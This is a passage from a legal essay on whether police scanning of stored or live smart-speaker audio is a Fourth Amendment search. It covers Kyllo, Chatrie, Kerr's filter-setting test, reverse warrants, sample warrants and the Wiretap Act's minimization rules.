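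Courts might find the analogy more convincing for a program that compares files with a list of known illegal images, since possessing those images is a crime. Household sounds have no obvious equivalent. Even a recording of a murder is evidence of a crime but not illegal to possess.

Dissenting in *Jacobsen*, Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could detect cocaine inside a building from the street. Under the majority's contraband rule, police could drive through a neighbourhood and check every house without a warrant or any suspicion, because the device would reveal only contraband. A scan of home recordings has the same reach, but it does not look for something illegal in itself, so the rule's justification does not apply.

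### Thermal imagers and front porches

The Court has since rejected part of what Brennan feared. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street to check for heat from marijuana grow lamps. The imager showed only that part of the house was relatively hot. The Court held that this was a search, because in the home "all details are intimate details". In *Caballes* it explained that a thermal imager, unlike a drug dog, could also reveal lawful activity, such as someone taking a bath. In this respect, a scream detector is much more like the imager than the dog.

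*Kyllo* is an imperfect fit. Its rule covers technology that is not in general public use, and the government could argue that speech recognition is, because almost every phone now has it. But people cannot run it on their neighbours' stored recordings. The agents in *Kyllo* also aimed their own sensor at a house, whereas a smart speaker belongs to the household and sends the audio out by itself. That difference raises again the question of whether the household really shared the recording, and after *Chatrie* it probably did not.

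In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), officers led a drug dog onto the porch of a house, where it smelled marijuana. The Court held that this was a search because visitors have implied permission to walk up and knock, but not to bring a police dog to look for evidence. Smart speakers are a reasonable parallel. People who talk to Alexa permit Amazon to process their words so that Alexa can answer, and that permission does not obviously extend to checking the same words for crimes on behalf of the police.

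The majority in *Jardines* relied on the officers' physical presence on the porch, which a scan of a company's servers does not involve. But Kagan, joined by two other justices, wrote separately that the sniff had also violated the family's privacy under *Kyllo*. Since she later wrote *Chatrie*, the government would be taking a risk if it assumed that the contraband rule covers homes.

### Kerr's filter-setting argument

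Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, distinguishes three ways to measure how much a scan searches: by the size of the database, the filter's setting, or what the filter returns. Kerr thinks courts should look mainly at the setting and ask what the results reveal to people, explicitly or by implication.

A filter checks each record for a match and moves on if there is none. In his *Chatrie* brief, Kerr compares this to trying a key in a lock, which does not show anyone what is behind the door. When Google looked for phones near the credit union, police learned nothing worth knowing about the hundreds of millions of phones elsewhere, so Kerr would say their users were not searched.

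The results of a scan can reveal more than they appear to. If the company gives police only a list of account numbers, anyone who knows that the filter was set to find screams can infer that someone probably screamed near each account's speaker. Kerr's test covers this inference because it is based on both the filter's setting and its output.

Kerr's test can also cover what police learn when a scan doesn't return an account. If the company scanned 10 million households for screams, a missing account would reveal almost nothing. But if it scanned the 12 flats in one building for any speech between midnight and 1 a.m. and returned 11 of them, police would have good reason to think the twelfth was empty or its occupants were asleep. A court applying the test could reasonably find that police had searched all 12.

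Under Kerr's test, a request to "find every recording with a scream" would be a search of the households behind the 145,000 hits. The other 98.5% of households would have no grounds for complaint, but the search would still be large. If the police asked only for screams within half a mile of a known attack and within an hour before or after it, they might hear just a handful of clips. That would be a far smaller search under the test, even if the company's computers had to go through the same 100 million clips.

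Kerr's strongest practical point is that the number of records a computer checks depends on how a company has organised them. One company might sort its recordings by time and place, so that it can answer a narrow request by checking only a few. Another might have to check every recording it holds. Police would receive the same clips from both and probably would not know the difference, so it would be odd if only the request to the second company counted as a search of millions of homes. Even a demand for one named person's recordings might require a badly organised company to look through everyone's.

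*Chatrie* contains language that supports either answer. The Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's data, which fits Kerr's view, and it did not decide whether Google's other users had been searched too. But Kagan also worried that the government could pick whatever it wanted from a database that covered everyone, and she did not think that precise selection made the intrusion smaller. A judge who took that passage seriously might be reluctant to hold that a good filter keeps most of a scan from counting as a search.

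### When the filter is an AI model

Kerr's comparison with a key works well for a search for the word "Bradford", because anyone can read that setting and know what the computer is searching for. Kerr calls a digital filter "dumb", but that is much less true of a language model that processes every transcript and selects the ones that suggest a violent crime.

Kerr considers AI queries in the article. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, he exempts them from the filter-setting analysis because AI models are black boxes, so people often cannot explain why a model produced a particular result. If the note is right, the best-known argument for treating a scan as a limited search does not settle how to treat the kind of scan police would most likely want.

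A judge can read the scream detector's threshold, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but can't tell from it whether the detector will also flag laughter, crying babies or sex. With a language model, the instruction might be as vague as "find anything that sounds like abuse", and a small change in the wording or a new version of the model could flag recordings from a different set of families.

The *Texas Law Review* note nevertheless argues that courts should keep asking what becomes observable outside the machine. It draws on rulings by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a federal court that oversees some intelligence gathering. In 2023, that court approved rules that let the National Security Agency's computers label and organise intercepted communications without this counting as a query. The exemption no longer applied once a system presented information for people to inspect,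 or used it for an investigation even if nobody had looked at it. As *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains, the court considered the automated sorting much less intrusive than human review.

By analogy, a company could run a scream detector over all its recordings and store the labels, and police would conduct a search only when they asked for the labelled clips. The second half of the exemption is an important safeguard because the detector could automatically send a patrol car to a house, affecting the family without any officer hearing the recording. The surveillance court's own example was a program that put an American on a no-fly list without any human involvement.

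These rulings should carry only limited weight in a murder investigation. They concerned communications that the government had already collected lawfully by targeting foreigners abroad, and the court gave great weight to national security. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit also took a stricter view in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), treating a query of stored communications about an American as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, even though the government already held the data. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* prefers the surveillance court's approach, mainly because the rules on whom the government may target already limit what is in the database, but no comparable rules limit a database of recordings from people's homes.

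Storing a score for every clip would create a further risk, because police who were disappointed with the results above 0.8 could then ask the company for everything above 0.5. This would take almost no new computation, but people might hear hundreds of thousands more recordings. If courts adopt Kerr's test, they should treat each lower threshold as a new and larger search.

### Searching the whole database

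The opposing view is that police search every account when they make a company look through every account. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that geofence warrants were "general warrants categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment", partly because Google had to go through its whole database to find a few phones. The court still refused to exclude the evidence, according to Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants*. On the opposing view, a request for every scream is a search of all 10 million households, even if the detector finds nothing.

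Gorsuch's opinion gives this some support. He used an old dictionary definition of searching as looking over or through something to find something. He concluded that the government had searched Chatrie's data when it made Google "rummage" through it, and again when police examined the results. A program that checks a recording for screams is looking through it to find something. Gorsuch was writing only about Chatrie, whose phone was one of the hits, but his definition does not depend on whether the searcher finds anything.

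Ordinary intuition also somewhat supports the view. Suppose police sent a small robot through every house in a town to look for a missing child, and it reported only if it found her. Most people would say the police had searched their house, even if no officer ever saw inside. Kerr could answer that the robot physically enters the house, which is a search in the older sense, while a scan of a server does not enter the home. But people would object mainly because the robot went through their home without permission, and people whose recordings were scanned might feel the same way.

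The whole-database view has the weakness Kerr identified, because it makes constitutional rights depend on how a company stores its files. It also gives police little reason to write a careful filter. Under this view, a request for one unusual phrase and a request for every scream are equally intrusive if both search 10 million homes, even though detectives would hear many more people's recordings in the second case.

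Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that the Fourth Amendment exists largely to stop the government from rummaging. He offers a test based on this purpose, which does not depend on counting records. He traces the idea to English cases such as *Wilkes v. Wood* (1763), in which the king's messengers broke open locks in a politician's house and filled a sack with his papers, hoping to prove that he had written an attack on the king. The Supreme Court extended the idea in *Boyd v. United States* (1886) by applying the Amendment to a demand for business invoices, even though no officer had entered a building or opened a drawer.

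Under Ferguson's test, police are rummaging if they seek "otherwise secured information in an unparticularized or overbroad manner". Courts would consider four harms: arbitrary power, searches that go beyond their original justification, intrusion into protected places such as homes, and exposure of embarrassing private information. Rummaging would count as a search, and an unreasonable one, even if police had a warrant. He cites smart speakers as an example of the problem that current law handles badly.

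The request for every scream does poorly on each part of Ferguson's test. Police have no reason to suspect any of the households, and they would be examining audio from inside homes. The hits would include family rows and intimate moments, and a detective investigating a murder might hear evidence of drug use or an immigration offence. A court applying the test would therefore reject the scan without having to decide whether a computer alone can invade someone's privacy.

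Ferguson's argument about rummaging would be less decisive about a careful request. Suppose police asked only for clips from one street, within ten minutes of a known killing, that contained both a scream and the victim's unusual name. The request would not be obviously overbroad, but the company's computers might still examine millions of recordings. The same is true of what Bambauer, in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), calls a filtered dragnet, which reports a record only when it very probably matches the crime. Ferguson would need to say whether rummaging depends on what the computer examines or on what the police ask for. His wording suggests the latter, which would bring him closer to Kerr on narrow requests than their different starting points imply.

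The two disagree more deeply about what the Fourth Amendment guards against. One possible harm is that an official learns private things, which doesn't happen when a machine checks a recording and discards it. The other is that the government has the power to check everyone, and that harm occurs before the scan finds any match. Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* expresses both concerns, so lower courts could reasonably rule either way.

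A defendant may not need a court to choose among these views. Police who hear a clip from the defendant's speaker have searched that clip under Kerr's view, under the view that the whole database was searched, and, if the request was overbroad, under Ferguson's. They should have had a warrant unless an exception applies. It is still disputed whether the warrant had to justify looking at recordings from one household, from the 145,000 households with hits, or from all 10 million.

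## Testing a warrant that covers many households

If scanning stored audio is a search, police will usually need a warrant. Defence lawyers will argue that no judge can issue such a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment forbids general warrants and an order to examine ten million households' recordings looks very much like one.

### What made a warrant general

In 1763 Lord Halifax, a British minister, issued a warrant ordering the king's messengers to find whoever had written, printed and published a newspaper issue that attacked the king. The warrant named no suspects. The messengers arrested 49 people, and the raid that led to *Wilkes v. Wood* was part of the same investigation. In the American colonies, customs officers carried writs of assistance, which let them search almost any building for smuggled goods without giving a judge a reason to suspect it.

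Officials with these papers had no evidence against most of the people they searched, and they chose whom to search. A reverse warrant may have only one of those faults. If a judge orders Google to list the phones near a bank during a certain hour, the police do not choose who appears on the list, but they lack evidence against nearly everyone on it. American judges disagree about whether this lack of evidence alone makes a warrant general.

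Older rulings about buildings support both sides. In *Zurcher*, the student newspaper case, the Supreme Court let police search the premises of people they did not suspect if the evidence was probably there. The government argued similarly in *Chatrie* that police had probable cause to believe Google held information that would help solve the robbery. But in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), officers with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender also searched a customer, and the Court held that they needed a reason to suspect him in particular. Courts likewise expect a warrant for a block of flats to specify which flat police may search.

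The government would describe a company's servers as one place that probably contains evidence, while a defence lawyer would compare them to a block of ten million flats. The defence's comparison is better after *Chatrie*, in which the court treated stored location records as something users reasonably regard as their own.

### From 19 phones to three

A man robbed the credit union in *Chatrie* of $195,000 at about 4.50 p.m. on 20 May 2019. He seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached. More than three weeks later police still had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant for a circle with a 150-metre radius, an area of about seven hectares that included a church.

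The warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement. Google first gave police location data, without names, for every phone inside the circle between 4.20 and 5.20 p.m. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025) reports that the data contained 209 location points from 19 accounts. Police then picked nine accounts, and Google showed them where those phones had been between 3.50 and 5.50 p.m., inside or outside the circle. Police narrowed the nine to three, and Google identified the account holders. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

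The warrant gave police very little guidance on how to choose among the phones. They were supposed to "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the phones' movements with what they knew about the crime. But they first asked for the extra data and account details of all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine phones they settled on had travelled to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

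Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps violated the Fourth Amendment, because police obtained more sensitive information at each step without persuading a magistrate that that particular information would reveal evidence of the crime. Jackson wrote that the warrant gave the officers a "roving commission", a phrase from an older wiretapping case. She did not say whether the initial list of 19 was lawful.

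Kerr, who supported the government, argued that geofence warrants are not inherently general and that limits on time and area made the first step particular enough. But even he thought it was unclear whether the second step was constitutional. Anyone drafting a warrant for audio should therefore avoid the equivalent step, which would let detectives who had heard one suspicious clip order the rest of that household's recordings from the same evening.

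The Supreme Court left the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, to decide whether each of the three steps was valid. It said that particularity usually depends on the area and period a search covers, and that judges should consider the technology involved. That advice suggests that some reverse warrants can be valid, but the justices did not reject the view that all of them are void. They sent back, among other questions, Chatrie's argument that the first step resembled a general warrant.

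A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. The court had scheduled argument by 20 October 2026, according to *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* from Mealey's, a legal news service, but no ruling had been reported by early December. Texas's highest criminal court and the Eleventh Circuit must also reconsider their decisions, which the Supreme Court set aside the day after *Chatrie*, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

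### How courts have ruled on reverse warrants

The main decisions so far point in several directions:

| Case | What police asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. James* (Eighth Circuit, 2021) | Phones that had used masts near a series of robberies | Warrants valid |
| *People v. Seymour* (Colorado, 2023) | Accounts that had searched for a house's address in the 15 days before an arson | Particular enough; court assumed there was no probable cause; evidence admitted |
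| *United States v. Smith* (Fifth Circuit, 2024) | Phones near a robbed mail driver during one hour | Geofence warrants always invalid; evidence admitted |
| *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (Pennsylvania, 2025) | Accounts that had searched for a victim's name or address in the week before an attack | Lead opinion found no protected privacy interest; evidence admitted |
| Mississippi tower dumps (federal trial court, 2026) | Phones that had used masts near at least two of six crime scenes | Such warrants always invalid; application refused |

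In *Smith*, Google had to search 592 million accounts to find three phones, and the Fifth Circuit judged the warrant by the number of accounts searched.

Judge Carlton Reeves took this reasoning further in August 2026, when he reviewed applications for tower dumps, orders for a phone company's records of every phone that connected to a tower during a stated period. According to *Signal Lost* (2026), an account of the ruling by the law firm Arnold & Porter, federal investigators wanted to solve gang-related crimes committed over 14 months. After a magistrate judge turned them down, they narrowed their request to 10 to 30 minutes of records from each of six places over two days, and only for phones that had connected near at least two of those places.

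The magistrate judge refused again, and Reeves agreed. He accepted that tower dumps are "uniquely effective" when the same people commit crimes in several places. But some of the masts served major highways, and he estimated that the search would cover thousands or tens of thousands of records. In his view, police needed probable cause for every phone in the dump. The two-place limit made no difference, because the phone companies would have to search all their records to apply it.

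That limit would probably have kept most innocent drivers out of the results, and a program that discards clips without a gunshot does much the same for innocent households. Under Reeves's reasoning, neither safeguard can make an otherwise invalid warrant valid, so a judge who followed him would have to refuse almost any scan of stored audio. An earlier ruling in the same investigation was less absolute about numbers. The magistrate judge contrasted the three phones in *Smith* with the thousands that a tower dump might cover, according to *S.D.Miss.: Because CA5 prohibits broad geofence warrants, cell tower dump warrant unreasonable*.

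Reeves's decision binds no other court. *Smith* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and the court in *James* accepted much weaker grounds for a tower dump. Arnold & Porter sees no clear route for the government to appeal, because there is no defendant and no warrant to review. FindLaw reports that the Justice Department chose to appeal anyway.

The keyword cases are a closer match for a search of transcripts. In *Seymour*, an arson at a Denver house killed five members of a family. Police suspected that the arsonists had looked up the address, and Google found a handful of accounts that had searched for it. Colorado's supreme court thought the warrant described the search precisely enough, but did not decide whether police needed grounds to suspect each person whose searches Google examined.

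In *Kurtz*, police investigating a rape learned that someone had twice searched for the victim's address a few hours before the attack. The searcher's IP address led them to John Kurtz, whose DNA matched. The lead opinion, which did not have a majority on this point, said that people who type ordinary searches into Google voluntarily give them to the company. *Chatrie* has since weakened that argument, at least for searches made on a phone. But the case is still a good example of a well-aimed police search, because hardly anyone except the victim's family and visitors had a reason to look up that address.

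Investigators had an even stronger link in the case of the ChatGPT prompt about Sherlock Holmes, because they had evidence against whoever wrote it before OpenAI searched anything. Their warrant dated the prompt to about 18 April 2025 and described ChatGPT's replies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant required OpenAI to provide the user's name, login details, session history and internet addresses for that month. As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have issued a binding ruling on such warrants.

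The Las Vegas homicide warrant may produce a ruling on a less certain link. Aldrete reports that Google calls it an "illegal general warrant". This is essentially the argument that won in *Smith*, but Nevada is outside the Fifth Circuit, so a judge there is free to reject that argument.

### A warrant for gunshots near a shooting

Suppose someone has fired several shots in Mill Street at about 9.45 p.m. and police have no suspect. A careful warrant for voice-assistant audio might read:

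> 1. The company shall use only account records to list its devices registered at addresses within 300 metres of 14 Mill Street.
> 2. It shall run the gunshot detector described in the affidavit, at the threshold stated there, on audio that those devices recorded between 9.40 and 9.50 p.m. on 3 March 2026.
> 3. It shall send the flagged clips to the court, without names, addresses or account numbers.
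> 4. The judge may release a clip to the police if it appears to contain evidence of the shooting. The police may learn whose device recorded it only if the judge finds probable cause to believe that knowing this will help solve the crime.

This warrant is fairly particular. It specifies the place, the time and the sound, and the company does not have to open recordings from anywhere else. That might distinguish it from *Smith*, where Google had to search every user's location data to find out who was nearby. Police also have almost no discretion, because a judge decides what they hear and whose name they get. Jackson's objection to the *Chatrie* warrant would not apply.

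Probable cause is a bigger problem. A circle with a radius of 300 metres covers about 28 hectares. If a suburb has ten homes per hectare and a third of them have one of the company's speakers, the warrant covers about 94 speakers. If each speaker makes six 8-second recordings over 16 waking hours, together they would make about six recordings in the ten minutes. The chance that any of them was recording at the moment of a single shot is only about 8%. In a dense city with 100 homes per hectare, there would be about 940 speakers and 59 recordings, and the chance would rise to about 54%.

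A burst of shots lasting 20 seconds would be easier to catch. The chance that a speaker recorded some of it would be about 24% in the suburb and 94% in the city. These figures are generous, since a speaker in a closed room might not pick up a shot fired 300 metres away. Reducing the radius to 100 metres would make each device more likely to pick up the shot, but would leave only a ninth as many devices. The smaller radius would therefore make the warrant more particular, but could also make the search less likely to find anything.

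I expect a cautious magistrate to want more than a map. The affidavit should estimate how many recordings exist and say what police hope to learn from them, such as the number of shots or a shouted name. In the suburb, an 8% chance of hearing a single shot is hard to call a "fair probability". A court might accept the same warrant in the city if it does not require separate grounds for each household.

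With only six or 59 clips to check, few innocent people would be exposed, and even a mediocre detector would probably raise no false alarms. But even a genuine hit would probably come from an innocent household, because most people who live near a shooting did not commit it.

### A warrant for a victim's name

Police with a dead woman and no crime scene might want something much broader:

> The company shall search all recordings and transcripts from users in the United States for the name "Helen Marsh" and give the police every match, with the name and address of the account holder.

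The warrant sets no limit on time or place, so its search term is less precise than it looks. The search would also produce many matches unrelated to the murder. Suppose ten of the victim's friends and relatives each ask an assistant to call her once a month, and the company has kept a year of recordings. That gives 120 matches. If 1,000 people share her name and their friends and relatives do the same, there would be 120,000. Software that often gets names wrong would miss some of these matches and add false ones.

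Police have no particular reason to think that the killer ever mentioned the victim to a voice assistant. The government could truthfully say that someone has almost certainly said her name to one, but a request from her mother to call her, for example, is not evidence of murder.

The discretion this warrant gives police is just as serious a problem. Police would receive everyone's name at once and could question whomever they liked, perhaps starting with people who had criminal records. Each match would also reveal that someone knew a Helen Marsh, and the recording might reveal why. Police could learn about someone's health from a call to a doctor or counsellor of that name. A court that takes the particularity rule seriously should not issue this warrant.

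The warrant would be better if it covered only recordings from the week before the murder that contain both the victim's name and her street address. The company could leave out her household and send the results to a judge without account details. That would be much closer to the warrants in *Seymour* and *Kurtz*, and would probably return very few recordings. Police would still need some reason to think the killer had asked an assistant about her. People planning a crime may well type an address into a search engine, but it is less clear that they would say it to a speaker.

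The strongest case for a nationwide search would resemble the ChatGPT warrant. If a kidnapper boasted online that he had asked Alexa an odd question on a certain day, police could ask Amazon who had asked it. A judge in the Fifth Circuit might still refuse the warrant, because Amazon would have to search everyone's transcripts to find him.

### When a machine hit points to a person

A hit gives police a reason to investigate someone but may give them very little reason to make an arrest. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an alert from a properly trained drug dog can provide probable cause for a search, although the defendant may challenge the dog's reliability. Courts could treat a well-tested audio detector similarly. The key factor would be the share of its hits that are correct, which falls sharply as the search widens.

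Even a correct hit may not identify a criminal. A gunshot in a recording shows that someone probably fired a gun near the smart speaker. The account holder could be the killer, the victim or a neighbour who was asleep upstairs. A judge could reasonably let police learn the name of a possible witness on that basis. But to arrest the account holder, police need probable cause to believe that he or she committed the crime, and the gunshot does not provide it.

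In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid over thefts of designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Facial-recognition software had matched him to a man on a shop's security video. The Louisiana detective's application for an arrest warrant did not mention the software and instead said that a "credible source" had identified Reid. He spent six days in jail before the authorities accepted that they had the wrong man.

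A program that searches millions of faces is quite likely to find an innocent person who looks like the suspect. If a detective then compares the two pictures and sees a resemblance, that is little further evidence, because the software picked the photograph for its resemblance. Voice matching has the same weakness, because a detective who listens to the closest match among ten million account holders will naturally think it sounds like the kidnapper.

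Police therefore need evidence that does not depend on the match. In Reid's case, they could have checked whether he was in Louisiana on the day of the thefts. For a voice match, they might check whether the person's phone was near where the kidnapper made the call. If that evidence is strong, a magistrate could approve an arrest even though the original hit was weak.

The magistrate also has to know that a machine was involved. An officer who relies on an audio hit should name the program in the affidavit and give its false-alarm rate, the number of recordings it searched, and the number of other hits it returned. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant if the officer deliberately or recklessly included false statements. Lower courts have applied the same rule to misleading omissions, so an officer who calls a program a "credible source" risks such a challenge.

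### Why evidence often survives a bad warrant

Under the good-faith exception, a court may admit evidence even if the defendant proves that the warrant was invalid. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court reasoned that exclusion does little to deter misconduct when officers reasonably relied on a warrant and the mistake was the magistrate's.

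Justice Alito listed the limits of the good-faith exception in his *Chatrie* dissent. Officers cannot rely on a warrant if they obtained it with statements they knew were false or made with reckless disregard for the truth, if the magistrate rubber-stamped it, or if the affidavit contained almost no supporting facts. They also cannot rely on a warrant so obviously defective that no reasonable officer would have trusted it.

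The good-faith exception has mattered a great deal for reverse warrants. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the trial judge in *Chatrie* admitted the location data because the law on geofence warrants was unsettled when police applied for theirs. Chatrie then pleaded guilty while keeping his right to appeal, and was sentenced to 141 months. He wants to exclude both the location data and the evidence it led to, which could include a gun, a confession and nearly $100,000 in cash, some of it in bands signed by the bank teller. The courts in *Smith* and *Seymour* also relied on the exception.

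Alito thought Chatrie's chances of excluding the evidence were "virtually zero", because the Supreme Court had never explained how to write a warrant for location data held by a company. Most of the Fourth Circuit judges who had earlier found a search also thought the warrant defective, but most of those would have admitted the evidence anyway. Justice Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit could reconsider good faith in light of the new ruling.

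The first police force to scan voice-assistant audio could make the same argument. Because no court has ruled on such a scan, its officers could say that the law was unsettled and that a judge had approved the request. Officers in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi would have a harder time making it because *Smith* has been precedent there since 2024. The Helen Marsh warrant might be bad enough to fail everywhere, though even a plain violation did not keep the evidence out in *Chatrie*.

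If a judge admits the evidence on good-faith grounds without deciding whether the warrant was valid, the law stays unsettled and the next officer can rely on the exception too. *Leon* allows courts to decide the constitutional question first, and Kagan cited it for that point. Judges should usually decide that question first when a technique is as new as an audio scan, even if the ruling doesn't help the defendant.

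Some states give defendants more protection. Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected the good-faith exception under the state constitution in 1991, so an invalid warrant there is more likely to lead a court to exclude the evidence. The exception also doesn't apply when a magistrate refuses an application, as in Mississippi, or when a company challenges a warrant before carrying it out, as Google is doing in Las Vegas. An objection at either of these stages could still prevent a scan of millions of people's recordings.

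## Ordering devices to listen

With a valid warrant for stored audio, police can obtain only speech that a device recorded, and an ordinary smart speaker has only about a 2% chance of recording any part of a five-minute attack. If police expect a suspect to discuss a robbery at home next week, they might prefer a live-listening order, which would make the speaker capture the conversation. Such an order would turn the speaker into a bug, which American law has regulated in detail since the 1960s.

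### The bug in the lawyer's office

*Berger v. New York* (1967) began with bribes for liquor licences. A bar owner secretly recorded an official, who said a licence cost $10,000 and suggested a lawyer to contact. A judge let investigators keep a recording device in the lawyer's office for 60 days. Investigators used what they heard to get a second device placed in another man's office, and about two weeks later they uncovered a conspiracy in which Berger was the go-between.

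The Supreme Court struck down the New York law that allowed this. The law did not require police to name a particular crime or describe the conversations they wanted, which gave them a "roving commission" to take everything anyone said. A single showing of probable cause covered two months of round-the-clock listening, which the Court compared to a series of separate searches. Police could keep listening after they had heard what they were looking for, and they did not have to notify anyone or report back to the judge.

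The Court contrasted this with *Osborn v. United States* (1966), in which two judges had let a witness carry a recorder to test a detailed claim that a lawyer was bribing jurors. Justice William Douglas agreed with the result in *Berger*, but he thought that a bug put "an invisible policeman in the home" and that no warrant could justify it.

For a few months after *Berger v. New York*, it was unclear whether any eavesdropping law could be constitutional. Justice Black wrote in *Katz v. United States* that *Berger* had seemed to create "insuperable obstacles" to such laws, and that *Katz* removed the doubt. Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act the following year.

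### What the Wiretap Act requires

The Wiretap Act covers bugs as well as phone taps. It protects "oral communications", which are essentially speech that people reasonably expect to be private. It governs the capture of new speech, while the Stored Communications Act governs recordings a company already holds.

Before federal agents can ask a judge for permission to use a bug, a senior official must approve the application. The Attorney General can delegate this approval only to a limited number of high-level officials, according to the Justice Department. The crime must also be on a long list in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, which includes murder, kidnapping, drug dealing, mail fraud and the theft of medical products. State police can seek orders for murder, robbery and other serious crimes that their state's law designates.

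Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, the judge must then find probable cause to believe that:

- a person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a listed crime;
- the bug will pick up particular conversations about that crime; and
- someone is using the place in connection with the crime, or the suspect rents it or commonly uses it.

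The judge must also find that ordinary methods have failed, or would probably fail or be too dangerous. Lawyers call this the necessity requirement. For example, detectives should not be allowed to use a bug if they could get the evidence by interviewing the neighbours.

An order lasts 30 days at most, though a judge can extend it after making new findings. It must end once police have what they wanted. Police must also practise minimization, which usually means they stop listening when the conversation becomes irrelevant and check back from time to time. If someone's life is in immediate danger, a specially designated officer may start listening without an order but must apply for one within 48 hours.

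The judge normally has to notify the people named in the order within 90 days of its end. The judge can choose whether to notify anyone else whose conversations the bug picked up, so a dinner guest might never find out.

If police break these rules, the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2024) prohibits using the conversations, or any evidence derived from them, at trial. A guest whose words the bug recorded can ask the court to exclude this evidence, which puts the guest in a better position than Timothy Verrill, who objected to a search of someone else's Echo. The Act contains no good-faith exception, though some federal appeals courts have read one into it.

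### One room or a million homes

These rules work reasonably well when police want to listen in a suspect's kitchen. Police can name the suspect, the crime and the room, and explain why they expect him to discuss the crime there. To listen in a million homes, they would need probable cause connecting each home to the crime or the suspect, and they would have none for nearly all of them.

The Act lets federal agents obtain an order without specifying the place when that is impractical, but they must identify the person they want to hear and cannot start listening until they know where that person is. This exception suits a case where a suspect keeps changing hotel rooms, but it does not help police who want all the smart speakers in Chicago to listen for someone planning a murder.

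Even if Congress removed these requirements, *Berger* would still apply. The Court objected to a law that let police record the conversations of everyone who entered one lawyer's office, so a law that allowed this across a whole city would be much harder to defend.

U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* (2026) counts 1,735 orders for taps and bugs that ended in 2025, down from 2,297 in 2024. These figures exclude foreign-intelligence surveillance. Drugs were the most serious offence listed in about half the applications, and homicide or assault in about 6%. Only 102 orders specified a location, so bugs in a particular room must be rare.

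The average wiretap ran for 47 days and cost $92,963. At that price, listening to a million homes would cost about $93 billion. But the computing needed to transcribe those homes for 47 days with the fastest software would cost only about $670,000, by the earlier estimate, or roughly as much as seven average wiretaps. Expense used to be a strong practical limit on this kind of surveillance, but it may not be for much longer.

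The published count might not reveal such a change. Judges and prosecutors must report every order, but one order covering a million homes would add only one to the total. The courts had received no matching data from prosecutors for 329 of the orders in the 2025 figures.

### Whether software can minimize

A program could transcribe everything said in the suspect's kitchen, keep the passages about the robbery, and delete the rest before an agent heard it. No reported American decision appears to settle whether that would satisfy the minimization rule.

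The main argument in favour is that agents would hear much less of the family's private life. Suppose the household talks for 90 hours in a month, one of them about the robbery. If the program catches 90% of the relevant hour and wrongly keeps 5% of everything else, agents will hear a little over five hours. A human listener who keeps checking back might well hear more, and would have to hear some of an irrelevant conversation to know it was irrelevant.

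The Act gives this argument some support, because it does not always require an agent to stop recording at the right moment. If people are speaking in code or a foreign language and no expert is available, police may record everything and minimize soon afterwards.

But that exception is narrow, which suggests that agents should minimize the interception of conversations in ordinary English as they happen. The Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, so a program that transcribes 90 hours of talk has arguably intercepted all of it, regardless of what it later deletes.

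Deleting the speech that the program discards probably also breaks the rules on preserving recordings, if that speech counts as intercepted. Police must, if possible, record what they intercept, protect the recording from editing and give it to the judge, who has it sealed. It must then be kept for at least ten years. Keeping the discarded speech means storing a month of a family's conversations for a decade, but if it is deleted, the defence cannot find out whether it included the suspect refusing to take part.

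A judge could seal the full recording, give agents only the passages the program selected, and let the defence apply to hear the rest. That seems a sensible reading of the Act for one room, provided someone has tested the program on noisy household speech.

Using a program to filter out irrelevant conversation would not make an order covering a million homes lawful. Such filtering, known as minimization, limits how police carry out an order, but the judge must first have grounds to issue it. The program's errors would also be a problem at that scale. If each home produces 90 hours of talk a month and the program wrongly keeps 5%, agents will receive about 4.5 million hours of irrelevant conversation every month.

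A more careful design would have the speaker listen for gunshots the way it listens for its wake word, and send nothing unless it detects one. Under Kerr's filter-setting test, homes whose speakers sent nothing would probably not count as searched. The Wiretap Act might not apply, because a gunshot is not something a person says. The Fourth Amendment would still apply, at least to the homes the detector flagged, and the government would need another law that let it make the company install the detector.

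### The car that listened

The closest precedent for a live-listening order concerns a car. In 2001, FBI agents in Las Vegas were investigating people whose car had a built-in assistance system, according to The Register's *Court limits in-car FBI spying* (2003). The system had separate buttons for emergencies, roadside help and information. If the car was stolen, the company running the system could open a phone line to it and listen through its microphone without the people inside knowing.

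The FBI obtained a series of 30-day orders requiring the company to use this feature on the suspects. The company obeyed the first order but resisted the next. A trial judge made it comply, and it appealed.

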